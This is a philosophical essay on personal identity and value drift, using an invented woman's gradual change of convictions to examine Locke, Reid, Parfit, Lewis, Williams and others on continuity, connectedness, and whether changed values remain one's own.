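# Personal identity and whether changed values remain one's own

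## The question, and the ideas about identity it needs

Philosophers of personal identity ask what makes someone one and the same person over a lifetime. John Locke set much of the agenda in the 1690s, and Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), supplied many of the arguments they still debate. The standard cases involve lost memories, swapped bodies and divided brains. But a person can also keep her memory and body while slowly losing her values, agreeing to each change.

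Agnes, an invented woman, has fifty convictions at twenty that she would defend in an argument, among them that nobody should own more than she needs and that a stranger abroad matters as much as a cousin. She gives away half her wages. Each year she revises one of the fifty. At twenty-six she cuts her giving to a third, because her more generous friends have burnt out. At thirty-three she has a daughter and decides that a child comes before strangers. At forty-one she buys a house, and at fifty a second one to rent out. Every New Year she thinks the latest change has made her a little wiser. Nobody has tricked or bullied her. By seventy she holds none of the original fifty convictions. She now thinks that large gifts to strangers mostly flatter the giver, and that a sensible person looks after her family and her property. At twenty, she would have found the woman she is at seventy contemptible.

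Her life raises three questions:

1. Identity: is the woman of seventy the same person as the woman of twenty?
2. Ownership: are the values she holds at seventy truly her own, or merely present in her?
3. Authority: should the woman of twenty, if she could see those values coming, defer to them?

People confuse these questions, which can have different answers. A cult that breaks its recruit leaves the same person with values that aren't hers. A man who talks himself into cruelty over twenty years may end up with cruel values that are entirely his own, but his younger self had no reason to defer to them. And people often defer to the judgement of others, such as a doctor or an older friend. So Agnes can't conclude "the values will be mine" from "it will still be me", and she can't conclude "I should go along with it" from either.

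### The same person and the same sort of person

Numerical identity means being the same thing at two times, however much its qualities have changed. Qualitative identity means being exactly alike. Two new coins from one mint are nearly identical qualitatively, but they are numerically distinct. Agnes is the reverse case, because she is one woman who has hardly any of the same qualities at the end as at the start.

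The ordinary phrase "a different person" obscures the difference between changing and ceasing to exist. Friends who say that Agnes is a different person now may well be right, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, their remark takes numerical identity for granted. Only someone who existed at both times can have changed between them. The friends mean that she has stopped being a certain sort of person. Whether she still exists is a separate question, and it is the one Locke and his critics worked on.

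### Memory, and the chain that repairs it

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, distinguished the man from the person. A man is an animal with one continued life, even as the matter that makes him up changes. A person is "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same thing at different times and places. Consciousness joins a person to her past, so she extends back exactly as far as she can be conscious of past acts and thoughts as her own. Locke's best-known example appears in York University's *Of Identity and Diversity*. The soul of a prince enters a cobbler's body, bringing with it the consciousness of the prince's past life. For Locke, the resulting person is the prince and is accountable only for what the prince did.

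Locke tied personal identity to consciousness largely to explain accountability. He thought it no fairer to punish the waking Socrates for what the sleeping Socrates thought, and the waking one never knew, than to punish a man for what his twin did. On his view, a self's concern for itself also extends as far as its consciousness does.

Later philosophers simplified this into a memory criterion, on which a past person is you if and only if you can now remember an experience she had (whether Locke held it is uncertain). Agnes easily meets this criterion, since she remembers the shared flat and the collection tins. But she can remember having had a conviction and now find it foolish. Locke wrote that a self owns its past actions, roughly in the sense that someone owns up to a debt. Owning an action in that sense doesn't settle whether the values behind it are still hers.

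In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid showed that the memory criterion leads to a contradiction. A boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy flag, and he still remembers the flogging. As an old general he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By the memory criterion, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy. Identity is transitive (if x is y and y is z, then x is z), so the general must be the boy. But the general has no memory of being the boy, so the criterion also implies that he is not the boy.

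The contradiction goes away if we count indirect memory. The general remembers the officer's campaign, and the officer at that time remembered the flogging, so the general is linked to the flogging through the officer. *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides, explains that indirect memory is to memory as ancestor is to parent. Your ancestor's ancestor is always your ancestor, though your parent's parent is not your parent. But the new relation is transitive because it no longer requires the two ends of a chain to have anything in common, and a chain of this kind joins Agnes at twenty to Agnes at seventy.

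The memory theory faced two more problems. First, remembering an experience seems to mean remembering that you had it, in which case memory presupposes the identity it was supposed to explain. Sydney Shoemaker and others therefore replaced memory with "quasi-memory", which is just like memory except that it leaves open whose experience it was. The second problem is dreamless sleep. Nobody remembers anything from it, even indirectly, so the memory criterion implies that the dreamless sleeper in your bed last night was someone else. Shoemaker responded by widening the link from memory to mental states in general. A person-stage is a person as she is at one time or over a short stretch of life. Two person-stages are psychologically connected if the later one's mental states depend in large part, by the right sort of causal route, on the earlier one's. Psychological continuity is an overlapping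 chain of such connections.

A value can depend on earlier values without preserving them. Agnes's belief at thirty-three that her daughter comes first may have grown out of her earlier convictions, even though it contradicts one of them. A theorist who counts causal dependence can call that a connection, while one who counts only the values that survive from stage to stage has to call it a loss.

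Some philosophers reject the psychological approach altogether. Eric Olson and Paul Snowdon defend animalism, on which a human person is a biological organism and lasts as long as the organism does. On this view, if surgeons move your brain into another head, you stay behind with an empty skull and the other person gets a new brain. Animalists generally concede that this sounds wrong, but reply that psychological theories have worse results, such as that nobody was ever a foetus, or that wherever a person sits, a separate thinking animal sits there too. Snowdon also doubts that the transplant intuition is as solid as it looks. Suppose a tumour will kill you unless surgeons replace your brain with a healthy donated one, wiping out your memories, plans and preferences. The loss would be terrible, but it isn't obvious that you would fail to survive. If he is right, Agnes could lose all fifty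 convictions in an afternoon and still exist that evening. Animalism gives the firmest answer available to the identity question, but it doesn't help with ownership, because it holds that a person persists however much her values change.

### Two survivors

Parfit's most famous case challenges the idea of identity itself. He imagines that his body is fatally injured, and so are the brains of his two brothers. Surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into each brother's body. Two people wake up, and each believes he is Parfit, seems to remember Parfit's life and has Parfit's character. Philosophers call them Lefty and Righty.

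Suikkanen's *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* sets out three possible answers to what happened to Parfit, and the trouble with each. The first is that he did not survive. But people do survive the loss of half a brain (surgeons sometimes remove a hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy), and it would be odd if he could survive the transplant of one half but not of both. The second is that he is only one of the two resulting people, but nothing about Lefty or Righty could make either the better candidate. The third is that he is both. Then, by transitivity again, Lefty is Righty, but they are plainly two people, unless one is willing to speak of a single person with two bodies and two separate streams of consciousness, which Parfit thought stretched the word "person" beyond recognition.

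Many psychological theorists respond with a non-branching rule, on which a future person is you only if she alone is psychologically continuous with you. The rule avoids the contradiction and makes fission a kind of death. It also means that a patient who cared only about continuing to exist should ask the surgeons to destroy one half of his brain, because he would cease to exist if they saved both.

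Parfit took this as a reason to stop caring about identity for its own sake. His psychological tie to Lefty is as rich as anyone's tie to their self tomorrow, and Righty's existence doesn't weaken it. So division is about as good as ordinary survival, even though it doesn't preserve identity. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival, the relation to a future person that justifies our special concern for our own future, must be this psychological tie, which he called Relation R.

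David Lewis disagreed with him and hoped to keep identity important. He argued that there were two people all along, who shared their early stages as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, lecture slides on Parfit, ask why a theory of rational concern should have to cover operations that may be impossible, if biological identity holds through every realistic event in a life. This objection has some force for Agnes, who has had no such operation, but it doesn't help her much. Her biological identity was never in danger, and she still wants to know what became of her values.

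Suppose that after fission Lefty gradually becomes a monk and Righty an arms dealer, each approving every small step. Fifty years later their values contradict each other, though both sets developed from the same man's values in the same way. The original man could perhaps let each set govern the life it belongs to. But if he has to decide before the fission what to do with his savings, he can't defer to both. So developing through approved steps isn't enough to give later values authority over an earlier person.

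### Which question the values question is

Marya Schechtman, in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), distinguished two questions that had both been called personal identity. The reidentification question, which Locke, Reid and the animalists were all working on, is whether two person-stages are stages of one person. The characterization question is which traits are truly a person's own and make her who she is. People mean this second question when they talk about an identity crisis.

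Characterization works differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traits that define someone in this sense are usually a small subset of those she has, and they can change. Two men might both be philosophers, parents and cyclists, but one might define himself as a philosopher and a parent, and the other as a man and a cyclist. Someone may even define himself by a trait he lacks, like a deluded man who thinks he is Napoleon and builds his identity on being an emperor. So feeling that a trait is central to oneself doesn't prove that one has it. Agnes, for example, might think of herself as generous for decades after she stopped giving.

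The question about her values is mainly one of characterization. Almost all theories of reidentification count her as the same person at twenty and at seventy, since she is one organism, has her memories, and is linked to her younger self by an unbroken psychological chain. The exceptions are views that require all of a person's stages to be directly connected with one another, so that a long enough life might contain more than one person. Even on those views, one would still have to ask whether the old woman's values are truly her own.

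The question goes beyond characterization. Parfit counted values among the connections that make up Relation R, as Suikkanen notes. If that is right, Agnes loses some of what matters in survival when she loses her values, even if she plainly survives.

### Values, and the values one would have

A person's values, in the sense that matters for Agnes's life, are the things she cares about for their own sake, over a long time, and uses to judge her options and her other wants. A craving for cake is not a value. Neither is a factual belief, though it's easy to confuse a change in beliefs with a change in values. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. When he learns this and asks for box B instead, his request changes but he still cares about the same thing. Similarly, if Agnes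 stops giving to a charity because she learns that it wastes the money, her values haven't changed. If she stops because she cares less about strangers, one of her values has changed. Often both kinds of change are involved, and Agnes herself may not know how much each contributed.

Fred's case is also the easiest example of idealized values, the values a person would hold after some improved process of learning and reflection. Many people find it natural to be guided by such values, since nobody wants to act on a mistake. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed that the first superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humankind would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were and had grown up farther together. He called this our coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would then act on it where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

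This process resembles Agnes's life, but is faster and better informed. Yudkowsky recognized the difficulty in a second version of the example, where Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and someone asks what his volition would be on how to build one. Fred would first need years of education, and Yudkowsky wondered whether today's Fred would recognize any of the Freds who resulted. He added that Freds from different possible histories would probably write different AIs, which is the same problem that Lefty and Righty raise. So he graded extrapolations by distance. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, it would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument. At long distance, he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

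If approved steps can carry Agnes to values that are no longer hers, they might do the same to Fred, and "this is what you would want" loses much of its force. If they can't, the twenty-year-old's horror looks more like Fred's attachment to box A. The two cases differ in a way that favours idealization. Each extrapolated step adds knowledge or better thinking by stipulation, while Agnes's steps only seemed like improvements to her. How much this difference helps depends on whether "improved" can be defined without relying on somebody's present values, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, among others, doubts.

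Yudkowsky is more cautious about authority than the proposal might suggest. He asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and pointed out that most Americans of 1800, even most abolitionists, would have recoiled from parts of the America of 2000. He thought distant future selves should have a strong say in warning us against something, but a much weaker one in urging us towards anything we can't understand. He wrote that he could imagine handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, "but I would want there to be a comprehensible reason."

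## Overlapping chains: continuity without resemblance

Agnes at twenty and Agnes at seventy agree about almost nothing, but a chain of psychological links connects them. Whether that chain gives the younger Agnes a stake in the older one's values depends on how strong each link has to be, and on whether the links matter in themselves or only as parts of the chain.

### Parfit's definitions

In *What We Believe Ourselves to Be*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit started from direct psychological connections. One such connection holds between an experience and a later memory of it, and another between an intention and the act that carries it out. A belief, a desire or any other psychological feature also makes a connection for as long as the person goes on having it. So a value that Agnes keeps from one year to the next directly connects two of her stages. Parfit then defined the following:

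- Psychological connectedness is "the holding of particular direct psychological connections". It comes in degrees, because there may be thousands of connections between two stages or only one.
- Strong connectedness holds when there are enough connections. Parfit doubted that anyone could define "enough" precisely, but he suggested that a day's connections suffice if they come to "at least half the number that hold, over every day," in nearly everyone's actual life.
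- Psychological continuity is "the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness".
- Relation R is "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause".

Strong connectedness isn't transitive. Parfit was strongly connected to himself the day before, when he was strongly connected to himself the day before that, and so on back for twenty years. But he had few memories of any particular day twenty years earlier, so he wasn't strongly connected to himself on that day. Continuity is transitive, like the indirect memory that linked Reid's general to the flogging, as long as the chains run the same way in time. Lefty and Righty are each continuous with the man whose brain the surgeons divided, but not with each other. Identity is also transitive, so of the two relations, only continuity could be what identity consists in.

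The clause about causes matters for changes of value. On the Narrow version of Parfit's criterion, a person's character stays continuous even through a radical change, provided the change has a normal cause, such as deliberate effort, ageing or a natural response to experience. Unwanted changes produced by tampering with the brain would break the continuity. Agnes's change clearly meets this condition. But Parfit thought that, for what matters in survival, any cause would do. On that wider version, a surgeon who replaced her convictions one a year would preserve Relation R just as well as her own reflection did. So Relation R can't settle whether her values are her own unless we restore the restriction on causes that Parfit dropped.

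### Replacing a hundred values one at a time

Suppose we divide Agnes's values more finely, into a hundred instead of fifty, and she replaces one of the original hundred every six months. Stages *m* and *n* then have 100 − |*m* − *n*| values in common, so value overlap, the share of one stage's values that another stage also holds, depends only on the number of steps between them.

Neighbouring stages always share 99 of her 100 values. At step 50, when she is forty-five, she still holds half the values she began with, just enough for strong connectedness if we apply Parfit's fraction to values alone. At step 51 she falls short, and by step 100 none remain. Yet every link in the chain is strong, so the woman at step 100 is continuous with the woman at step 0.

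The chain could have far fewer links. Step 50 shares fifty values with step 0 and a different fifty with step 100, so one intermediate stage is enough to join the ends. Continuity therefore doesn't require slow change. Someone who swapped half her values on Monday night and the other half on Tuesday night would, on this count, be strongly connected from each day to the next, but by Wednesday she would have none of Monday's values. Parfit imagined a similar case about memory, in which he knows that in two days he will remember only the experiences he has tomorrow. The chain of memories would be unbroken, but most people would think they had lost something they valued highly.

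Parfit counted values together with every other kind of connection, and thought there might be several thousand connections between a person today and the same person yesterday. If Agnes has three thousand, of which a hundred are values, she could lose all hundred overnight and keep 2,900 connections, or about 97 per cent. She would then be strongly connected to a woman with whom she shared no values. The total is close to useless for a question about values, so it helps to track value overlap separately.

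The model is also more orderly than a real life. If each step replaced a value picked at random from her current hundred, some steps would remove values she had recently acquired instead of original ones. On average, about half the original values would remain after step 69, and about 37 after step 100.

### Turning one degree at a time

Counting values works when a person either has a value or lacks it, but people often keep all their old concerns and change how much weight they give to each. A woman might start out caring only about the good of strangers. We can represent her values as an arrow of length one that points north, with east standing for the good of her own household. If the arrow turns one degree towards the east at each step, then after *n* steps the weight she gives to strangers is the cosine of *n* degrees, and the weight she gives to her household is the sine.

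| Step | Original values left, replacing one a step | Weight left on strangers, turning one degree a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 of 100 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.17 |

After ninety steps the arrow is at right angles to where it began, and Agnes is indifferent to strangers. If the arrow keeps turning, the weight she gives to strangers' welfare falls below zero, and she will accept some loss to her household to make strangers worse off. The list of a hundred cannot show this difference, because a value she has dropped and a value she now opposes both score zero.

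The losses also come at different times. By step 10 Agnes has lost a tenth of her original values, while the other woman has lost less than two per cent of the weight she gave to strangers. The arrow's ninetieth degree of turn removes more than a hundred times as much of that weight as its first. If she checks early on, she will find that she has lost hardly anything, and she will learn very little about where she is heading.

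The arrow reaches a right angle in ninety steps only if it keeps turning the same way. Most people have far more than two concerns, so their arrows can turn in many directions. If each one-degree step went in a random direction among a large number of concerns, ninety steps would typically leave the woman only nine or ten degrees from her starting point. Steady drift needs a steady push, and in Agnes's life the daughter and the house are candidates, since both pull her concern away from strangers. The angles also depend partly on how we measure. We could count the good of strangers in pounds or in lives saved, and switching units would change most of the angles between the same sets of values.

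### Central values

Neither model, as it stands, accounts for some values being more central than others. Agnes's belief that a stranger abroad matters as much as a cousin supports many of her other convictions, while her view that one shouldn't buy new clothes supports very few.

Suppose ten of her hundred values carry half the total weight and the other ninety share the rest equally. If she replaces the ten central values first, her weighted overlap with her starting values falls to half by step 10. If she replaces them last, it doesn't fall to half until step 90. She makes the same hundred replacements at the same speed in both cases, but strong connectedness with the start ends eighty steps earlier in the first.

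It isn't clear whether Parfit's definitions allow some connections to have more weight than others. Anomaly's *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (2008) treats each connection as either holding or not, so the strength of connectedness depends on how many connections hold, as a rope's thickness depends on how many strings it has. That fits the rule about half the usual number. But in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, his 1976 reply to David Lewis and John Perry, Parfit described direct relations as varying in strength as well as number, and one of his later examples makes little sense without such weights. He imagined that only two things gave his life meaning, the struggle for socialism and the qualities he found in Wagner, and that he was about to fuse with a Conservative who hated Wagner. The resulting person would be a tone-deaf floating voter. Parfit thought this might be nearly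 as bad for him as death, even though he need not lose any memories in the fusion.

He also did not think that a person with half the usual connections to him would be half as good as survival. The value to him of a future person depended on how closely they were connected and on what he thought of that person's features. If hypnosis rid him of his laziness, his fear of flying and his nicotine addiction, he would lose three connections and be glad. Values are an awkward case because a person judges her features by her values. Agnes can easily be glad to lose a habit she dislikes, but she would find it much harder to welcome losing a conviction while she still holds it.

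The answer to "how much of Agnes is left?" can also depend on how old she is when she assigns the weights. At twenty she would put her conviction about strangers near the centre, but at seventy she may look back on it as a phase.

### Past selves and ancestral selves

The phrase "my future self" covers both relations. Parfit proposed separate words for them in *Personal Identity* (1971), where he imagined beings who reproduce by dividing, like amoebae. Their family histories form a branching tree. Each individual is as close to its immediate offspring as you are to yourself tomorrow, since the offspring seem to remember the parent's life and carry out the parent's intentions. Further down the tree, the memories fade and new ambitions replace the old. A remote descendant might still inherit the ability to speak or swim, but nothing that set the ancestor apart.

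Parfit suggested that a being that repeatedly divides call anyone further down its branches a "descendant self" and anyone on the line behind it an "ancestral self". These words imply only continuity. He kept "future self" and "past self" for individuals to whom the being had some direct connection. Such connections come in degrees, so past selves ranged from "my most recent self" to "hardly one of my past selves". Anyone on the line behind it with no direct connection was merely an ancestral self.

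Parfit then applied the idea to beings with everlasting bodies, who never divide but whose memories and traits last for only a few centuries. When one of them says "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas", the listener can't assume that the speaker remembers it, or that the explorer was at all like him. Parfit thought these beings should use "I" for the parts of their lives to which they had the strongest connections, and "an earlier self" for the rest. He thought we could do the same. If someone warns you not to act against your own interests because you will regret it, you could reply, "Not even one of my future selves. Just a descendant self."

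At twenty, Agnes could not say this about the whole woman of seventy, who still remembers the shared flat. The old woman is a distant future self if we go by memory, but only a descendant self if we go by values alone. Parfit thought speakers could choose between such phrases, provided they had the underlying facts right.

By 1984 he was more cautious about talk of successive selves. He compared it to dividing English history into Anglo-Saxon, Medieval and Tudor England, and warned against taking it literally. He also noted that it suits only lives with a sharp break. Where connectedness declines smoothly, he wrote, we have to talk directly about its degree. Agnes's life has no sharp break, so she would do better to say how many of her old values she has kept than to say that an earlier self held them.

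### Methuselah's limit

David Lewis wanted a more definite answer about very long lives. The biblical Methuselah lives for 969 years, and if his psychology changes as ours does, the old man will have almost nothing in common with the youth. Lewis took a person to be a collection of stages in which every stage is R-related to all the others. Methuselah's early and late stages aren't R-related, so they can't belong to the same person. According to Parfit, Lewis thought it should be literally true that Methuselah "will be a different person after one and a half centuries or so".

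As the "or so" suggests, any exact maximum length for a person is arbitrary. Methuselah's connections to his youth dwindle a little at a time, and nothing special happens after 150 years. Parfit raised the same objection to sharp lines in general with his Combined Spectrum, in which surgeons turn him into Greta Garbo by tiny steps.

Applying Lewis's definition to Agnes's hundred values makes the arbitrariness easier to see. (Lewis wouldn't have done so. He thought talk of becoming a different person was extravagant in lives as short as ours, and he didn't count by values alone.) If stages of one person must share at least fifty values, Agnes's life contains fifty-one people. One lasts from step 0 to step 50, the next from step 1 to step 51, and the last from step 50 to step 100. At forty-five she is a stage of all fifty-one. If we lower the threshold to forty shared values, there are forty-one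 people instead, and nothing in her life gives us a reason to prefer either threshold.

Parfit replied that Methuselah only becomes a different sort of person. A numerically new person would require a break in continuity, and there is none. So there is one Methuselah and one Agnes, though connectedness fades in both lives. Lewis had granted that Relation R has degrees "in principle", and Parfit answered that it has them in every actual life. Identity is all or nothing, so it can't vary with a relation that weakens from decade to decade.

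### Is the chain enough?

If only continuity matters, Agnes at twenty should be as concerned for herself at seventy as for herself tomorrow, even though she will have none of her current values by then. If connectedness matters too, her reason for special concern weakens as the connections are lost, and any part of that reason that rested on shared values is gone by step 100. Even if only continuity matters, Agnes can care about her future self and still hope that nobody acts on what she will want at seventy, just as someone who expects to be drunk by midnight might hope that nobody acts on what she wants then.

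Parfit wavered on whether connectedness or continuity matters more. In 1971 he suggested that connectedness was the more important element in survival. He said much the same when he defined the terms in *Reasons and Persons*, but a hundred pages later he wrote that both relations matter and that he knew of no argument for ranking one above the other. He was sure, though, that continuity couldn't be all that matters, and he gave three reasons. We want to keep our memories, not merely to have each day's memories overlap with the next. We would regret losing the loves and aims we have now. And most of us value some aspects of our character and want them to stay as they are.

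The reason about loves and aims applies most directly to Agnes. Parfit pointed out that he could stop loving everyone he loved without any break in continuity. He also argued that he must care more now about achieving what he now cares about, and so must regret the prospect of losing those desires. Finally, he wanted his life to have some overall unity, and a life can be continuous and still shift abruptly from one enthusiasm to another.

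This affects how much a person should do for her old age. Lewis had imagined someone wondering whether to save for the "tiresome old gaffer" he would become. Parfit agreed that saving was in the man's self-interest, because self-interest covers every part of a life equally, but thought that acting against it need not be irrational. If what matters in survival comes in degrees, a person may have a good reason to care less about her seventies when few of her present hopes and ideals will survive until then, whereas caring less simply because they are far off is a bias about time. Agnes may be acting on this reason when she gives away half her wages and saves nothing. In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman goes further and tries to bind his older self in advance. Parfit added in a note that we might start to consider neglecting one's old age morally questionable, since it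 would disenfranchise later selves.

All of this assumes that psychological relations give us some reason for special concern, which Parfit called the Moderate Claim. On the rival Extreme Claim, only a deep further fact, such as the persistence of a soul, could give us such a reason, and if there is no such fact, nobody has any special reason to care about her own future. Parfit found both claims defensible and admitted that he had no argument that we should accept the moderate one. Anomaly also stresses that the Moderate Claim allows Agnes to care less as the connections weaken but doesn't require her to.

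Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, thinks that Parfit's case for connectedness rests on an ambiguity. Keeping our memories and ideals matters to us in the sense that we badly want to keep them, but it doesn't follow that we have less reason for special concern about ourselves once we have lost them. Similarly, parents often badly want their children to be successful and happy, but don't love them any less if they aren't. Suppose you learn that you will develop Alzheimer's disease, and that after it has taken most of your memories and plans, someone will torture you. If connectedness were the basis of self-concern, this should frighten you less than the news that you will be tortured with your mind intact, but Steuwer can't see why it should.

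Steuwer also describes a case in which the change is good. A young woman from a working-class family is deciding whether to go to university, and foresees that it will change her greatly. If connectedness were the main basis of self-concern, she would have to discount the benefits because a rather different woman would enjoy them. Efforts at self-improvement would look stranger still, since the better they worked, the less reason she would have had to make them.

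David Shoemaker replies that people who improve themselves on purpose stay connected through the intention to improve, which the earlier stage forms and the later one fulfils. Steuwer accepts this for deliberate improvement, but points out that some people improve without meaning to. A man might have a child for other reasons while foreseeing that fatherhood will make him more responsible. He may also wish he were more responsible, and fatherhood would fulfil that wish. But Steuwer sees no reason why one wish about his character should outweigh all the ordinary desires he loses.

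The torture case is persuasive, but a victim's values hardly affect how bad torture is. It would be just as bad for Agnes at seventy as at twenty. At twenty, she might give up a great deal to spare the woman of seventy pain, but nothing to help her buy a third house to rent out. If that attitude is reasonable, concern about a future person's suffering may require only continuity, while concern that her projects succeed depends on sharing them to some extent. Steuwer would then be right about the dread of torture, and Parfit about the regret of losing one's aims.

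David Brink has proposed that continuity comes in degrees and is greater when the individual links are stronger. Agnes, who keeps 99 values in 100 at each step, would then have more of it than the woman who changed all her values in two nights. Steuwer objects that transitivity is defined only for relations that either hold or don't. One could answer this with a family of continuity relations, each with its own minimum strength of link, but then the weakest link would fix the strength of the whole chain. St Paul, who changed sharply once, on the road to Damascus, would be less continuous than someone who drifted from one way of life to another for decades, so long as no single change of hers was as large as his conversion. Steuwer thinks this makes little sense, since St Paul's life has a clear story with one interruption and the other life has no clear story. If continuity is simply on or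 off, Agnes is no more continuous for having changed slowly. Any advantage of slow change would have to come from something else, such as the chance to think about each change before making the next.

### Plans that need a future self

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, bases her objection to Relation R on what action requires. She grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes her identical to whoever will occupy her body later. But she has to decide what to do, and most of what people care about, such as careers and friendships, takes years. To choose such a thing, she has to regard herself as the one who will carry it out. She concludes that you are one continuing person "because you have one life to lead". If that is right, Agnes's fifty years belong to one agent however many convictions she lost, and the practical basis of their unity doesn't weaken when psychological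 connections do.

Anomaly replies that Korsgaard's argument works only for shorter stretches. A friendship can last months, and a rewarding project a few weeks. Both need some continuity in the people involved, which a defender of Relation R already accepts, but it doesn't follow that a single agent lasts a whole biological life. Korsgaard also argues that even if a succession of agents occupied one body, the present agent would have to identify with some future one to have reasons for her plans. Anomaly accepts this but denies that it undermines Parfit's view, because the future self a planner needs to carry out her plan can be someone closely connected to her.

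Agnes's case shows that a person can be continuous with her earlier self without resembling her in an important way. If Agnes planned at twenty to give away half her wages for life, she was counting on herself to keep doing so at thirty and at fifty. At both ages she was still continuous with the woman who made the plan, but she no longer had the value it depended on.

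## Spectrum arguments: where values would stop being ours

Agnes's 100 values changed one at a time until none of the originals remained. If her values at twenty were her own and her values at seventy aren't, they must have stopped being hers along the way, but each step looks far too small to have caused that. Philosophers have mostly studied this as a puzzle about survival. They start with a case in which a person clearly survives, change it in tiny steps, and look for the place where survival could stop. Their reasoning only partly applies to values.

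### One operation, described twice

In *The Self and the Future* (1970), the philosopher Bernard Williams described a single operation in two ways. In the first, A and B enter a machine, and afterwards the person with A's body has B's memories and character, and the person with B's body has A's. Beforehand, each chooses selfishly which of the two resulting people will get $100,000 and which the experimenter will torture. Suppose A asks for the money to go to the person with B's body. If that person gets it, he will remember making the choice and be glad of it. If he is tortured instead, he will complain that he chose as he did to avoid it. Williams thought this made a strong case that A has moved into B's body, and that a sensible person would identify with his memories and character rather than his body.

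In the second description, a man who has you in his power tells you he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten his warning and everything else you now remember. You will seem to remember a different past, which he will copy from the brain of someone now living. Williams couldn't see why this should comfort you. But this is what happens to A in the machine, described without the other half of the exchange.

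To see where the fear might go wrong, Williams set out six operations, each followed by torture:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories, and his character changes too.
3. A's character changes, and he acquires false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. A's new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. The surgeon copies them from B's brain, leaving B as he was.
6. The surgeon also copies A's character and memories into B.

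From the first case to the third, more and more of A's psychology changes. The later cases differ only in where his new psychology comes from and what happens to B. Williams argued that if A has reason to fear the torture in one case, he has reason to fear it in the next. He clearly has reason to fear it in the first, and the last step makes no difference to A. So he should fear it even in the sixth case, the exchange that had seemed to move him into B's body.

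Williams concluded that, until someone shows what is wrong with the principle that you can fear future pain whatever psychological changes come before it, A should perhaps choose selfishly to have the pain go to B's body, though "it would be risky." He also noticed that the description favouring memory and character presents A and B from outside, while the one favouring the body concerns what you yourself should expect. According to Ninan's *Williams on the Self and the Future* (2021), much of the later discussion has been about what to make of this. Some philosophers still resist the principle itself. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* (2013), for example, argues against the idea that self-interested concern requires physical continuity.

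Williams chose pain because, as with the Alzheimer's patient, it is about as bad whatever the victim cares about. That limits what his argument can show about values, since many other evils depend on character or belief. If you are terrified of heights and learn that you will soon be on top of a steep mountain, you have reason to be afraid. You no longer have that reason if you learn that someone will first cure you of the terror. Agnes is in a similar position at twenty when she looks ahead to a life of rent books and family lunches, because by seventy she will enjoy it.

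Williams added that people can also dread a change in itself. Many would refuse a machine that offered endless pleasant experiences, and many recoil from contented madness, though neither would appall them once it had happened. Agnes's horror at the woman of seventy is a dread of this kind, and it is not evidence that the woman will be someone else. If anything, Agnes is assuming that she will be the one who changes.

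### Napoleon and Greta Garbo

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit extended Williams's few cases into a full range, the Psychological Spectrum. A surgeon has many switches, each of which erases a few of Parfit's memories, supplies a few apparent memories of Napoleon's life, or moves his character slightly towards Napoleon's. There is a possible operation for every number of switches, from none to all. If the surgeon flips them all at once, the man who wakes up is wholly like Napoleon and has no psychological connections to Parfit.

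The crucial premise is that no single switch could make the difference between surviving and ceasing to exist. It seems absurd that Parfit would live if he lost a certain number of memories and die if he lost a few more. But if no switch makes the difference, he survives every operation in the range, including the one that leaves him exactly like Napoleon. This seems to refute the view that psychological continuity makes someone the same person.

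Parfit supposed that the first two switches would make him more bad-tempered and stop him being upset by seeing people killed. He treated these as small changes, and they are small for the question of whether he survives. But no longer minding killings would be among the largest changes a decent man's values could undergo. The size of a step therefore depends on whether the spectrum concerns survival or values.

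Parfit then built a Physical Spectrum, in which scientists replace 1, 50 or 99 per cent of his cells with exact duplicates, or destroy him and make a replica from new matter. The same kind of reasoning suggests that he would survive without any physical continuity. Someone could accept both results and hold that either kind of continuity is enough for survival, so Parfit combined the two spectra to rule out this view.

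In each successive case of the Combined Spectrum, scientists replace a larger share of Parfit's cells with cells unlike his own, and the person who wakes up is a little more like the film star Greta Garbo at thirty. Near the start, he enjoys acting and has something of her eyes. Near the end, she has a few of his habits and memories. At the far end, the scientists destroy Parfit's brain and body and make a perfect replica of Garbo out of new matter. Parfit clearly does not survive this. Either there is a sharp line somewhere between the cases where he survives and the cases where he dies, or in the middle of the range there is no answer to whether the resulting person is Parfit. He found it very hard to believe that a few cells could make the difference between life and death, and harder still if no evidence could ever show which cells they were. He concluded that there is no answer in the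 middle, and that a person's continued existence involves nothing beyond physical and psychological facts that come in degrees. He called this the Reductionist View.

These operations happen all at once, whereas Agnes's values change over fifty years. Parfit noted that this difference matters for physical continuity. A ship can continue to exist while repairs gradually replace all its wood, but a body that scientists destroy and rebuild from new matter is not physically continuous with the old one. Agnes's change is like the ship's, so a proper spectrum for her would need separate overnight operations, one replacing ten of her values, another fifty, and another ninety. She might well refuse the operation that replaced fifty, even though she accepted the same fifty changes one at a time.

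### The heap of values

Agnes's life can also supply a version of the argument about ownership:

1. The values Agnes holds at twenty are hers.
2. If a set of values is hers, and she makes one tiny change to it that she approves of, the new set is hers too.
3. A hundred such changes lead from the values she holds at twenty to the values she holds at seventy.
4. So the values she holds at seventy are hers.

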